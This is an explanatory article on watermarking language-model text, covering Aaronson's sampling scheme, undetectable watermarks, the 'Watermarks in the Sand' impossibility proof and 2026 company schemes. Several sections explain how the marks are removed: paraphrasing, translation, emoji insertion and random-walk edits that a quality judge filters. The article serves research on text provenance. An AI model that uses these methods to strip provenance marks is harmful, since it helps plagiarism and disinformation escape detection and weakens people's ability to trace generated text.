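# Scott Aaronson's text watermark and the "Watermarks in the Sand" impossibility result

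## How Aaronson's watermark works

A text watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a language model's maker adds to text as the model generates it, so that a detector with a secret key can recognise the text later. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, found a way to place such a signal in the choice of words without making any word more or less likely. In 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Ben Edelman, Boaz Barak and three coauthors proved that, under stated assumptions, no watermark can withstand a determined attacker who wants to keep the text's quality. The two results are compatible, since Aaronson has said from the start that paraphrasing removes the mark, and Barak (2023), in *The Impossibility of (Strong) Watermarking*, acknowledges that weaker marks are still useful.

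### Tokens, chance and keys

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 100,000 tokens in the GPT models Aaronson worked with. Software outside the neural network then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token.

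Entropy measures how uncertain the choice of the next token is. An even choice between two tokens has one bit of entropy, and a forced choice has none. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson gave the low-entropy example "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT puts more than 99% of the probability on "hill". Nearly every token in a list of the first 200 primes is forced. No watermark can work well on such text. Mantri and Wang (2026) explain in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, notes from an MIT course, that if a person and a model would both write the same string, a detector must either wrongly flag the person's text or miss the model's.

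The scheme also needs a pseudorandom function, a standard cryptographic tool that takes a secret key and an input and returns a number that looks random. The same key and input always give the same number. Without the key, no efficient method can do noticeably better than guessing at telling the outputs from truly random numbers.

A detector's false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked texts that it wrongly flags. For a keyed watermark, this rate depends more on the key than on prose style. For any text written without knowledge of the key, however formulaic or odd, it is the chance that a randomly drawn key would make the text look marked. A classifier trained to spot "AI-sounding" writing has no comparable guarantee, and Aaronson expected such classifiers to get worse as models came closer to human writing.

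### From a 2022 lecture to the Simons talk

Aaronson, a quantum-computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out the scheme in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype. Aaronson first described the scheme publicly that November in a talk to a student club, which he published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He reported there that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

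In the lecture, Aaronson named plagiarism by students, propaganda that floods blogs with seemingly on-topic comments, and the imitation of someone's writing style to incriminate them as possible misuses. He added fraud and copyright violation in the abstract of a later talk, *Neurocryptography* (2023). He argued that most bad uses of a language model depend on hiding that a model was involved, so one tool could hinder many of them at once. OpenAI could have kept a searchable log of every output instead, but that might reveal what other people had used GPT for.

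Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme, and OpenAI never deployed it. In an August 2026 blog post, *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, he recalls sitting down to write the paper and finding that other researchers had already absorbed the idea and moved past it. The scheme spread through slides, talks and other people's write-ups. One of these, Fu's *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* (2024), identifies the scheme's core as the Gumbel-max trick, a known sampling method.

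Aaronson gave his best-known talk on the scheme on 17 August 2023, at the Simons Institute's workshop on large language models and transformers in Berkeley. His blog post from that month, *Palate cleanser*, links to the video and slides. *Watermarking of AI-Generated Text* (2023), an explainer by the law firm Cravath, follows the lecture step by step. According to the explainer, the watermark does not affect output quality, and anyone with the key can identify marked text with high statistical certainty. The mark survives word changes and reordered sentences as long as most short runs of words stay intact. The explainer also notes that the watermark adds no signal where the model has no real choice of next word, and that sophisticated users can remove it, which wide access to the key would make easier.

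Aaronson conceded in the 2022 lecture that the detector will miss GPT's output if someone has another AI paraphrase it. In the AXRP interview in April 2023, he added that a student could ask for the essay in French and run it through Google Translate, and said there was no known defence. His position was the same in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025), where he said that every detection method has workarounds, though most academic cheaters put in little effort.

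### Choosing the token

At each step the software feeds the pseudorandom function the key, the preceding c tokens and a candidate next token i. Out comes a number r_i between 0 and 1. The prototype used runs of five tokens, so c was 4. The model, meanwhile, supplies the probability p_i of each candidate. The software then outputs the token with the largest value of

r_i^(1/p_i).

In an example from Cravath's explainer, the text so far is "I went to the library before it", and five words could come next (the last column follows from the other two).

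| Next word | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| rained | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| opened | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.2 | below 0.001 |
| snowed | 0.05 | 0.4 | below 0.001 |

"Rained" has the highest score and is chosen, although "closed" was more probable. The exponent 1/p lowers the scores of improbable words the most. For "snowed", r is raised to the power of 20, so it would have to be very close to 1 for the word to be chosen.

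The handicap turns out to be exactly right. Suppose token i has drawn the number x. A rival j loses to it if r_j^(1/p_j) is smaller than x^(1/p_i), in other words if r_j is smaller than x^(p_j/p_i). Since r_j is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that happens with probability x^(p_j/p_i). All the rivals lose together with the product of these probabilities, and because the rivals' p_j add up to 1 − p_i, the product is x^((1−p_i)/p_i). Averaging over every value that x could have taken gives

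∫₀¹ x^((1−p_i)/p_i) dx = 1 / ((1−p_i)/p_i + 1) = p_i.

So token i comes out with probability p_i, as it would without the watermark. Goldwasser, in *Watermarking Large Language Models*, proves the same thing by imagining that each token has an alarm clock that rings at a random time, at an average rate of p_i. The token whose clock rings first is chosen. A clock's chance of ringing first is its share of the total rate, which is p_i because the probabilities sum to 1.

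Schemes with this property are distortion-free: averaged over keys, each token keeps the probability that the model gave it.

### Detecting the mark

The detector has the text and the key. It does not have the prompt, so it cannot reconstruct the probabilities, and it turns out not to need them. For every token in the text it recomputes r from the key, the token and the c tokens before it, and adds up

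ln(1/(1−r)).

This quantity is small for most values of r and grows quickly as r nears 1. "Rained", with r = 0.9, contributes 2.30, where "closed" would have contributed 0.36. A person writing without the key chooses words independently of r, so each term averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Over N tokens, the sum averages N with a standard deviation of √N, as long as the text doesn't repeat runs of tokens, because a repeated run would count one random number twice.

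In watermarked text, the chosen token tends to have a high r. When two tokens are equally likely, the scheme chooses the one with the larger r, and its term averages 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. When k tokens are equally likely, the average is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, a harmonic number. When only one token is possible, the average is 1, the same as in human text.

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens scores about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. If every token was an even choice between two options, the marked version scores about 300, some 7 standard deviations higher. If half the tokens were forced and the rest were even choices, it scores about 250, or 3.5 standard deviations higher. A normal approximation understates how often unmarked text scores this high, because the true distribution of the sum has a longer upper tail. The exact probability that an unmarked passage of this length reaches 250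 is about one in 2,000, and the probability that it reaches 300 is about three in ten billion.

Halving the average entropy per token halves the gap, and because the noise grows only with the square root of length, reaching the same confidence then takes four times as many tokens. In Aaronson's theorem, as described to AXRP, the number of tokens needed grows as (1/δ²) · log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the tolerated chance of error. The number therefore rises much faster as entropy falls than as the tolerated chance of error shrinks.

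### What editing does to the score

Each term in the sum depends on c + 1 tokens, the scored token and its context. Change any one of them and the pseudorandom function returns a fresh, unrelated number, so the term falls back to an average of 1. If an editor replaces a random fraction e of the tokens, a given term survives with probability about

(1−e)^(c+1).

With c = 4, replacing a tenth of the tokens leaves 59% of the terms intact and lowers the score of the 200-token passage of even choices from 7 standard deviations to about 4. Replacing a fifth leaves 33% intact and lowers the score to a little over 2 standard deviations, which is too weak to support an accusation. Replacing half leaves 3% of the terms intact.

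The damage also depends on where the edits fall. Moving a whole paragraph affects only the first four terms of each displaced piece. Replacing every fifth token leaves no run of five intact, whereas random replacement at the same rate would spare a third. This leads to Aaronson's rule of thumb that a watermark meant to withstand the change of one word in K should use runs shorter than K. One of the tricks conceded in the 2026 post is an extreme form of this attack, in which a user asks the model to put an emoji between words and then deletes the emojis. Nearly every context the detector checks then differs from the one the generator used.

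The watermark would survive more editing if it used a shorter context. But short contexts recur often, which affects whether the watermark leaves the distribution of the model's text unchanged.

### Does the mark change the text?

In *How Claude’s text watermark works*, published on 14 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic promised that its watermark would have no practical impact on the quality or content of what its Claude models write. Anthropic's method builds on Google's SynthID watermark, which Aaronson says builds on the 2022 scheme. The next day John Gruber of the technology blog Daring Fireball responded with *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*. Gruber argued that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing and that a tool should pick the best word every time. Because a watermark sometimes promotes a worse word over a better one, he concluded,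 "by definition it must make text worse."

Aaronson replied sharply in the comments under the August 2026 post. He argued that Gruber had missed the purpose of pseudorandomness, which is that a reader without the key cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones. The watermark had no original text to spoil, he argued, because the original was "only ever a cloud of probabilities" until the software drew from it. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment*, from December 2025, explains more calmly that the scheme leaves the model's probabilities as they are and changes only how the software uses them. Bitsplitting's blog post *AI Can’t Adulterate its Own Writing* similarly argues that watermarking happens while the model is selecting tokens, before there is any finished writing to adulterate.

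Gruber actually described a different watermark, the red/green scheme of John Kirchenbauer and colleagues, and the argument does work against that one. At each step, the key sorts the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software gives green words a bonus. Suppose the model rates one word at 90% and another at 10%, each word is green half the time, and the bonus multiplies a green word's odds by about 7.4. The model then chooses the lower-rated word more often. Averaged over keys, that word's share rises from 10% to about 17%, whereas under Aaronson's rule it stays at 10%.

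The remaining complaint is about sampling itself. Always taking the model's top choice means running it at temperature zero, which most chatbots don't do, with or without a watermark. In a follow-up that one of Aaronson's commenters quotes, Gruber granted that a harmless watermark was possible but thought it highly unlikely, and he asked for examples. Examples can't settle the question, because the model could also have written any watermarked text without the watermark.

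The scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged only when averaged over keys, and in practice the key stays fixed. Whenever the same c tokens recur, every candidate gets the same r as before, and if the probabilities are also the same, the scheme picks the same token. The basic scheme therefore returns the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Repetition can also occur within a single answer. Suppose a user asks for a string of random 0s and 1s, with each digit a token at even odds. If c = 4, the string must fall into a loop of at most 16 digits, because four binary digits have only 16 possible arrangements. No single choice is worse than it would have been without the watermark, but the choices are no longer independent of each other, and a patient user could notice. Aaronson suggests mixing in some true randomness, which restores variety but weakens the signal.

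### Christ, Gunn and Zamir's undetectable mark

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) try to close this gap in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They note that Aaronson's guarantee appears to hold only as long as no two outputs share a run of tokens beyond a certain length. Under their stricter standard, a watermark is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling the marked model from the original, even if it can send any number of prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers. Such a watermark also preserves the quality of the text, since any noticeable drop would reveal the watermark.

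They start from a simple version that is far too slow. It generates whole responses until the keyed function maps one to a string of b zeros, and the detector checks for those zeros. Unrelated text passes with probability 2^(−b), so a false positive rate of one in a million requires about a million drafts per answer.

The practical construction first rewrites tokens as bits, about 17 per token for GPT-4. Each bit has a secret number u between 0 and 1. The software outputs a 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise, which preserves that probability exactly. The detector adds ln(1/u) for every 1 and ln(1/(1−u)) for every 0. Unmarked text averages 1 per bit, while watermarked bits average 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69, when the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability.

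All of this would work for a single response, but to answer many prompts, the generator needs fresh values of u each time, and the detector must be able to recover them from the text alone. Christ and colleagues get them from the response itself. The software first draws bits truly at random, without a watermark, and keeps a running total of how improbable the output is. Once the total passes a threshold, that opening stretch becomes the seed. The pseudorandom function combines the seed with the key to produce the values of u for the rest of the response. A stretch that improbable will practically never occur twice, even if a user sends the same prompt a million times, so the function gets a new input each time and its outputs look new. If the prompt forces a particular answer, the total never reaches the threshold and the software adds no watermark. The detector doesn't know where the seed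 ended, so it tries each possible opening stretch in turn.

The guarantee has two drawbacks. A response of length L must contain entropy on the order of √L times the security parameter (roughly, the key's length in bits) before the detector is sure to find the mark, so short or predictable answers can go undetected. Edits also do more damage, because a change inside the seed spoils every term that depends on it, whereas one changed token in Aaronson's scheme spoils at most five terms. Christ and colleagues reduce this problem with a second version that can detect the mark in any excerpt of the response with enough entropy.

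Later work has tried to get both properties at once. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a practical scheme, tested for robustness and efficiency, and a theoretical one, which is the only one of the two with a formal proof of undetectability. Undetectability protects a watermark only from being noticed. Christ and colleagues themselves proved that a user with a fairly strong form of query access to the model can remove any undetectable watermark, using a number of queries proportional to the length of the text.

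## The proof that strong watermarks are impossible, and its assumptions

The removal attack of Christ and colleagues works only on undetectable watermarks. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, November 2023) describes a single attack on every kind of watermark and proves that it succeeds if two assumptions hold. The proof is short, and the strength of the result depends almost entirely on whether those assumptions are true.

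### Strong and weak watermarks

Zhang and colleagues call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly reducing quality. A weak watermark has to survive only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words. It must at least survive copying and pasting.

Quality here means how well a response answers its prompt, so the attacker may change what the response says. A student who wants a good grade on an essay, for example, can swap one argument for another that is just as good. Earlier attacks, such as paraphrasing, tried to preserve the meaning, but an impossibility result that covers every watermark can't require this. If the prompt asks for a story, the model could hide its signal in the characters' names, and an attacker who had to keep the names could never remove it.

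### What the theorem states

The attacker has two tools, which the theorem treats as black boxes, or "oracles". The quality oracle scores any response to a prompt from 0 to 1. The perturbation oracle makes a small random change to a response, for instance by blanking out a few words and filling the gap again. The changed response is at least as good as the previous one with probability at least ε_pert, a fixed positive value that may be small.

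In the proof, each sufficiently good response is a point, and two points are linked if the perturbation oracle can turn one into the other. The theorem assumes that a chain of links leads from any point to any other, and that the numbers of steps in which a walk can return to its starting point aren't all multiples of some number greater than one. Under these assumptions, the position of a random walk gradually becomes independent of where it started. The mixing time, t, is the number of steps after which it is practically independent.

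Under these conditions, the attacker removes the watermark with no loss of quality with probability about

(1 − ε_pos)/2,

where ε_pos is the detector's false positive rate. The attack needs on the order of t/ε_pert calls to the perturbation oracle, with t taken as the longest mixing time for any prompt. If the false positive rate is 10%, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. The factor of one half appears because this version assumes a connected network only for responses of at least median quality, so it covers only about half of the marked texts. An extended version assumes connectedness at lower quality levels too, and brings the success rate close to 1 − ε_pos. An attacker without the key can't expect to do better than that.

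Keeping the detector secret doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker never uses the detector and doesn't need to know which watermark the model uses. Zhang and colleagues' proof also holds if the detector sees the prompt, which Aaronson's detector does not, and if the watermark uses the model's internal workings.

### The random walk

The attacker first asks the quality oracle to score the marked response, and treats that score as a floor. The attacker then requests a small change and has the result scored. If the score is at or above the floor, the attacker keeps the change; otherwise, the attacker goes back to the previous version and tries again.

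Once the number of accepted changes reaches the mixing time, the text is practically a random draw from all the responses above the floor. Because the attacker made that draw without the key, the detector flags the text with a probability of at most about ε_pos, as it would an essay by someone unaware of the watermark.

Suppose a text has 100 positions, and either of two words would do equally well at each. The text then has 2^100, or about 10^30, good versions. A secret key determines one word from each pair, and the marked model always uses that word. The detector counts how many words match the key. Unmarked text matches the key in about 50 places, with a standard deviation of 5, so a detector that requires at least 75 matches has a false positive rate of about three in ten million.

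The attacker picks a position at random, tosses a coin to choose between its two words, and repeats. A given position escapes each re-choice with probability 0.99, so after n re-choices the expected number of untouched positions is

100 × 0.99^n.

After 460 re-choices, about 1 of the original words remains on average. Each of the other words has an even chance of matching the key, so the text matches it in 50.5 places on average. The attacker has seen at most a few hundred of the 10^30 versions and has learned nothing about the key. The attacker could have stopped after only 70 re-choices, because the average is already just below 75 matches by then.

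Every new word choice in this example preserves quality. If the attacker had to guess among ten words at each position, and only two were good, the quality oracle would reject four out of five guesses. The same 460 accepted changes would then take about 2,300 attempts. The theorem divides by ε_pert to account for these rejected guesses.

### When the walk gets stuck

Now suppose the 100 positions form 20 groups of five, and the words in each group have to agree, as the verbs in a passage should all be in the past tense or all in the present. Each group has two good versions, so there are 2^20 good texts, or about a million. A key that picks one version of each group gives a watermark with a false positive rate of about one in a million.

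Changing any single word now makes the text worse, so the quality oracle rejects every one-word change and the text stays as it was. Changing five random words at once helps only if they make up a whole group, which happens about once in four million tries. An attacker who understood the grouping could rewrite one group at a time and would need about 60 rewrites.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) suggest that good responses may form separate "islands". For example, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would both be good answers to a request for a story, but the texts halfway between them would probably be a muddle. The paper suggests crossing between islands by letting the quality drop for a while or by making larger edits that take the context into account. The theorem allows larger edits, since a perturbation can be any random change, but its attacker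 rejects every edit that takes the quality below the floor.

### The defence of the assumptions

Zhang and colleagues accept that the perturbation assumption fails for some prompts. If a prompt asks for the solution to a set of equations that has only one, in a prescribed format, there is only one good answer, so the attack's random walk has no other good answer to move to. But a watermark can't work there either, because it needs more than one good answer to choose from.

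Zhang and colleagues defend the quality oracle with the rule of thumb that judging is easier than writing. A model that can write a good essay should be able to recognise one, so the attacker can ask the watermarked model to grade each draft. Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, add that a grade or a yes-or-no answer has too little entropy to carry a watermark, so watermarking the model's output doesn't stop the attacker from using the model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule of thumb has no formal proof.

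Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacker needs only an unmarked open model much weaker than the marked one. If the attack required an equally good model, it would be pointless, because the attacker could just have that model write the essay. The weaker model only has to fill short gaps acceptably some of the time, because the judge throws out the failures. In their experiments, the gap-filling model wrote far worse text than the marked model when working alone.

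"Watermarks in the Sand" also predicts that the balance will shift further towards the attacker, because better models are better at judging and editing text but don't make watermarks easier to embed. The paper illustrates the extreme case with a thought experiment in which a prompt has N good responses and the attacker adds a condition that only one response in N meets by chance, such as a limit on the text's hash (a number that a fixed formula computes from the text). On average one good response is left, and a model that finds it can't embed a watermark because it has no alternatives to choose from. The models of 2023 couldn't evaluate even simple hashes. A stronger model would still need a formula simple enough to work backwards from, since trying 10^30 candidates one by one is infeasible.

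### Two objections from Aaronson's readers

Two commenters on Aaronson's August 2026 post were less convinced. Alex Selby pointed out that equally good versions of a text may exist that small changes would never reach, because they require complete rewrites. DavidM made the same point. He also pointed out that the theorem measures the attacker's work in units of the mixing time, which its conditions allow to be astronomically long, and so he doubted that the paper should call the attacker "efficient". Aaronson replied to neither comment. In the post itself, he says only that the result suggests no watermark will be completely foolproof "under plausible assumptions".

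"Watermarks in the Sand" only partly answers the first objection. It points out that a perturbation can change more than a few words, and that good texts the model would almost never write can be given little weight. It also argues that watermarks themselves typically rely on large parts of the space of good responses being connected. This last argument is weak because the model writes each response from scratch, so a watermark needs many good responses but does not need small edits to connect them. For example, the text with 20 groups can carry a watermark even though no single-word change connects its versions.

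DavidM also complained that the assumption practically gives the attacker a random sample of good responses, which would make the result obvious. That is close to the truth, but the theorem also shows that small edits and a judge are enough to produce such a sample, provided the walk mixes.

On the second objection, DavidM is right about the formal theorem. The paper's abstract lists efficient mixing among the assumptions, but the theorem itself requires only that the network is connected and the walk has no fixed rhythm. The paper quotes a general bound on the mixing time,

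t ≤ O( 1/(1−g) · log(1/(π_min · ε_dist)) ).

Here π_min is the long-run probability of the rarest response, ε_dist is how far the walk can be from fully mixed when the attacker stops, and g is the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the walk's matrix of transition probabilities. The closer g is to 1, the longer the starting point affects where the walk is likely to be.

The number of good responses enters the bound only through a logarithm, so a huge number doesn't by itself make the walk slow. In the example with 100 free choices and 10^30 versions, 1/(1−g) is 100 and the logarithm is about 74 if ε_dist is 1%, which gives a bound on the order of several thousand steps. The layout of the network matters much more. If the same versions formed a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours, mixing would take on the order of 10^60 steps. The paper gives no value of g for real text,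 and Harel-Canada and colleagues consider it infeasible to compute.

Even so, existing watermarks are still vulnerable, because the attacker only needs to get the detector's score below the threshold, which can happen long before the walk has mixed. Aaronson's watermark depends on runs of a few tokens, so an attacker could erase it by rewording sentences without leaving the island. Islands protect only a watermark encoded in larger choices, such as the plot of a story or the order of an argument. Selby would like to see a fully "semantic" watermark of this kind, and expects that removing it would take more serious effort but probably still be feasible. Aaronson writes that recent semantic watermarks seem to work but lack theoretical guarantees.

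### How much change a weak watermark can survive

In the December 2023 talk, Barak said weak watermarks have "several applications" but named none. According to the paper, a weak watermark can help keep AI-generated text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and trace the exact text that carries it.

Cryptographers have since worked out how many changes such a mark can survive. Their main tool is the pseudorandom code, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn introduced in 2024. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a string of symbols so that a reader can recover it after some symbols change. A pseudorandom code does this with strings that look random to anyone without the key. To make a watermark, as Mazor, Morgan and Pass explain in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, the software generates a secret codeword and steers the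 model's output towards it as far as it can without changing the model's probabilities.

For example, if the output is bits and the model gives 0 and 1 equal chances, the software outputs the codeword's bit. If the model gives 1 a 90% chance, the software outputs 1 whenever the codeword has a 1, and 80% of the time when it has a 0. The overall chance of a 1 is still 90%, and the output agrees with the codeword 60% of the time. The code treats the disagreements as errors to correct, along with any that an editor adds later.

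Christ and Gunn's watermark survives random replacement of just under half the bits, if solving equations that contain errors is as hard as is usually assumed. A second version also survives random deletions, but it needs a further, unproved assumption about the errors that arise when the software embeds the codeword. Both versions tolerate scattered changes, whereas the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir needs a long stretch of text to stay intact.

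Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra went further with a code that survives insertions, deletions and replacements, even when an adversary chooses them and they affect nearly all of the text. Their guarantee requires a large vocabulary and a lot of entropy. In any sufficiently long stretch, a fixed share of the tokens must have entropy proportional to the maximum, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Mazor and colleagues need only a fixed share of tokens with a single bit of entropy each, but their main guarantee covers only random replacements of just under half the tokens.

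Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* that if the output consists of bits, no such scheme can reliably survive changes to more than half of them. With q possible symbols, the limit is a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols. Three of the researchers had also worked on *Watermarks in the Sand*.

The proof replaces every symbol with a random one. If the symbols are bits, about half of the replacements match the originals, so only about half of the string changes. The resulting string is completely random and has no connection to the watermark, so a detector with a low false positive rate must reject it. Such a detector therefore cannot tolerate this many changes. The argument needs no quality oracle, no perturbation oracle and no assumption about mixing. Francati and colleagues also construct codes that come as close to the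 limit as desired, using a pseudorandom function and a public counter that nobody can tamper with.

In the example with two words per position, a longer text comes closer to the limit. With 100 positions and a threshold of 75 matches, the mark survives any 25 changes. With 10,000 positions, unmarked text matches the key about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of 50. A threshold of 5,250 is then five standard deviations above the average, as 75 is with 100 positions, and the mark survives changes to 47.5% of the words.

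These guarantees don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because they hold only while the number of changes stays below a limit. The theorem's attacker may change as much of the text as necessary, provided the quality doesn't fall. In the 100-position example, 460 re-choices change about half the words, which is at the limit for two symbols.

The coding limit doesn't take quality into account. If the symbols are tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is 99.999% of the text's tokens, and the random replacements in the proof would turn an essay into gibberish. An attacker who wants a usable essay has to find replacements that preserve its quality, and the theorem guarantees success only if the two oracles exist and the walk mixes quickly enough.

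## What experiments show about detection and removal

Zhang and colleagues also implemented their attack and tested it on three published text watermarks. The watermarked text came from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, which continued news articles for about 200 tokens. T5-XL, a weaker open model that fills gaps in text, served as the perturbation oracle. The quality oracle was a small open model trained on human preferences, with a grammar corrector or GPT-3.5 to catch simple errors it missed.

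The three watermarks were the red/green scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a variant by Zhao and colleagues that should withstand a limited number of edits, and a distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues chose these three because the code was public, which ruled out Aaronson's scheme. Aaronson recalls that Kirchner tested it inside OpenAI.

Kuditipudi's scheme chooses tokens by the same rule as Aaronson's, but it takes the random numbers from a long secret list instead of computing them from the preceding tokens. Replacing a word therefore spoils one term of the score, whereas it could spoil five in Aaronson's prototype. An attack that erases Kuditipudi's mark through small edits should erase Aaronson's even more easily, although the experiment doesn't test this.

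The detection scores below are in standard deviations above the average for unmarked text.

| Watermark | Score before attack | Score after attack | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchenbauer and colleagues | 6.2 | 1.6 | −0.09 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8.2 | 1.5 | −0.08 |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | 3.5 | 0.7 | −0.07 |

Zhang and colleagues aimed to bring the average score below 1.645, the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%. The average for Kirchenbauer's scheme is only just below it, so a detector with that threshold would still catch a good share of the attacked texts. But a 5% rate is far too high for accusing anyone. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about 3.1, well above all three averages.

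The scores also show that the walk stopped before it had fully mixed, since fully mixed text would average zero.

GPT-4 judged the quality of the results but was not used in the attack on text. It compared each attacked text with the marked original twice, once in each order, because it tends to favour whichever text comes first. A strong preference for the attacked text counted as +1, a strong preference for the original as −1, and anything else as 0. An average of −0.09 means that strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the attacked text by about 9 in every 100 comparisons. This small average may understate the loss of quality, because slight preferences count as zero and the averages include only texts on which the attack succeeded.

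As a check, Zhang and colleagues had T5-XL write 40 continuations by itself, and GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text to T5-XL's every time. Longer texts didn't help the detector much, since the score kept rising with length for unattacked text but levelled off for attacked text.

A later version of the paper adds attacks on two image watermarks, Stable Signature and the default watermark of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack repainted small patches of each image and kept the acceptable results. The p-value is the chance that an unmarked image would look at least as marked as the one tested. Its average rose from below 0.00002 for both watermarks to 0.06 for Stable Signature and 0.21 for Stable Diffusion's watermark. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the models that made the images.

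### How textGrain limits the key's influence

The attack experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used small models. The newest measurements come from companies that have to mark the text their products generate. OpenAI published its method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, but its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

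With Aaronson's basic scheme, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. textGrain avoids this by letting the key influence the choice of token without determining it. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, gives an example from Xiang Li, the first author of the textGrain paper. After "The weather today is very", a model gives "warm" and "cold" equal chances. Half of all keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over keys, each word keeps its 50% chance, so the scheme is distortion-free. With any one key, either word can still come up.

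The even choice has one bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits. Fixing the key has therefore removed 12% of the entropy, whereas Aaronson's rule would have removed all of it. textGrain sets a limit on this loss, called the entropy budget β. If H is the entropy of the model's own choice, the average entropy left once the key is fixed must be at least

(1−β) · H.

To stay within the budget, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into groups and fill a table with random numbers, one row for each group and a fixed number of columns. It spreads each group's probability over the columns, favouring cells with high numbers, without changing any group's total or exceeding the budget. It then uses the key to select a column and draws a token with fresh randomness, according to the probabilities in that column. The detector reconstructs the groups, the table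 and the column from the key, looks up the number for each token's group, and adds up a score much like Aaronson's.

The extra variety weakens the signal. *TextSeal2*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, proves that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, found a further disadvantage of textGrain in predictable text that someone has edited. In their analysis, as the text's length of n tokens grows, the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrinks as n^(−a), and the chance that the model picks a token other than the most likely one shrinks as n^(−b). With a fixed number of columns, some detector can find textGrain's mark if a + b is below 1/2. For Aaronson's sampling, a + b/2 below 1/2 is enough. The two conditions are the same when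 b is zero, meaning the text doesn't become more predictable as it gets longer.

The difference comes from improbable tokens. Under Aaronson's rule, such a token is chosen only if its random number is extremely close to 1, so its selection is strong evidence of the mark. In textGrain, an improbable group can get at most the highest number in its row, and with few columns that number is often unremarkable. More columns reduce the disadvantage. Aaronson's own detector wouldn't benefit from the difference, because adding up the scores has the same limit as textGrain, a + b = 1/2. Only a detector that treats extreme values specially can do better.

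### Detection before and after editing

OpenAI set its detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector caught roughly 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages in psychology texts. In mathematics, where the model has fewer ways to say the same thing, OpenAI calls the detection rates "substantially lower".

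樊 reports that in 400-token texts, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%.

A rough calculation shows why replacing a few words with synonyms can sharply reduce detection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average score for unmarked text. If the scores of marked texts follow a normal distribution with the same spread, a detection rate of 92% means that they average about 3.7 standard deviations above the unmarked average. That figure would have fallen to about 2.7 after the lighter editing and 1.4 after the heavier. Replacing the first tenth of the words therefore removed only about a quarter of the signal, but that pushed many texts below the threshold. The formula for Aaronson's scheme gives similar losses if each term depends on a run of three or four tokens.

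The 17% also assumes that the changes are scattered. If an editor rewrote only one continuous quarter of the text, nearly three-quarters of the signal would survive, and by the same calculation the detector would still catch about two-thirds of the texts. People who revise a draft often do something in between, so neither figure measures ordinary editing.

### Keyrings and the companies' comparisons

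The French company Mistral returned to Aaronson's sampling rule in December 2026 with *Keyrings and TextOrca*, which describes a watermark, Keyrings, and its detector, TextOrca. The software holds several sets of keys and secretly picks one for each request, so that it doesn't give everyone the same answer. Within that request, the key and the context determine each token, as in Aaronson's scheme. An optional setting adds some fresh randomness, which increases variety but makes the watermark a little harder to detect.

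Unlike Aaronson's detector, which counts all tokens equally, TextOrca gives some tokens more weight than others. It then computes an upper bound on the probability that unmarked text would score as high. Mistral has used a computer to check the proofs of the method's guarantees.

The detector found 91% to 95% of watermarked 256-token responses from Mistral's model at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a university checking 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about one, compared with ten at OpenAI's 1% rate.

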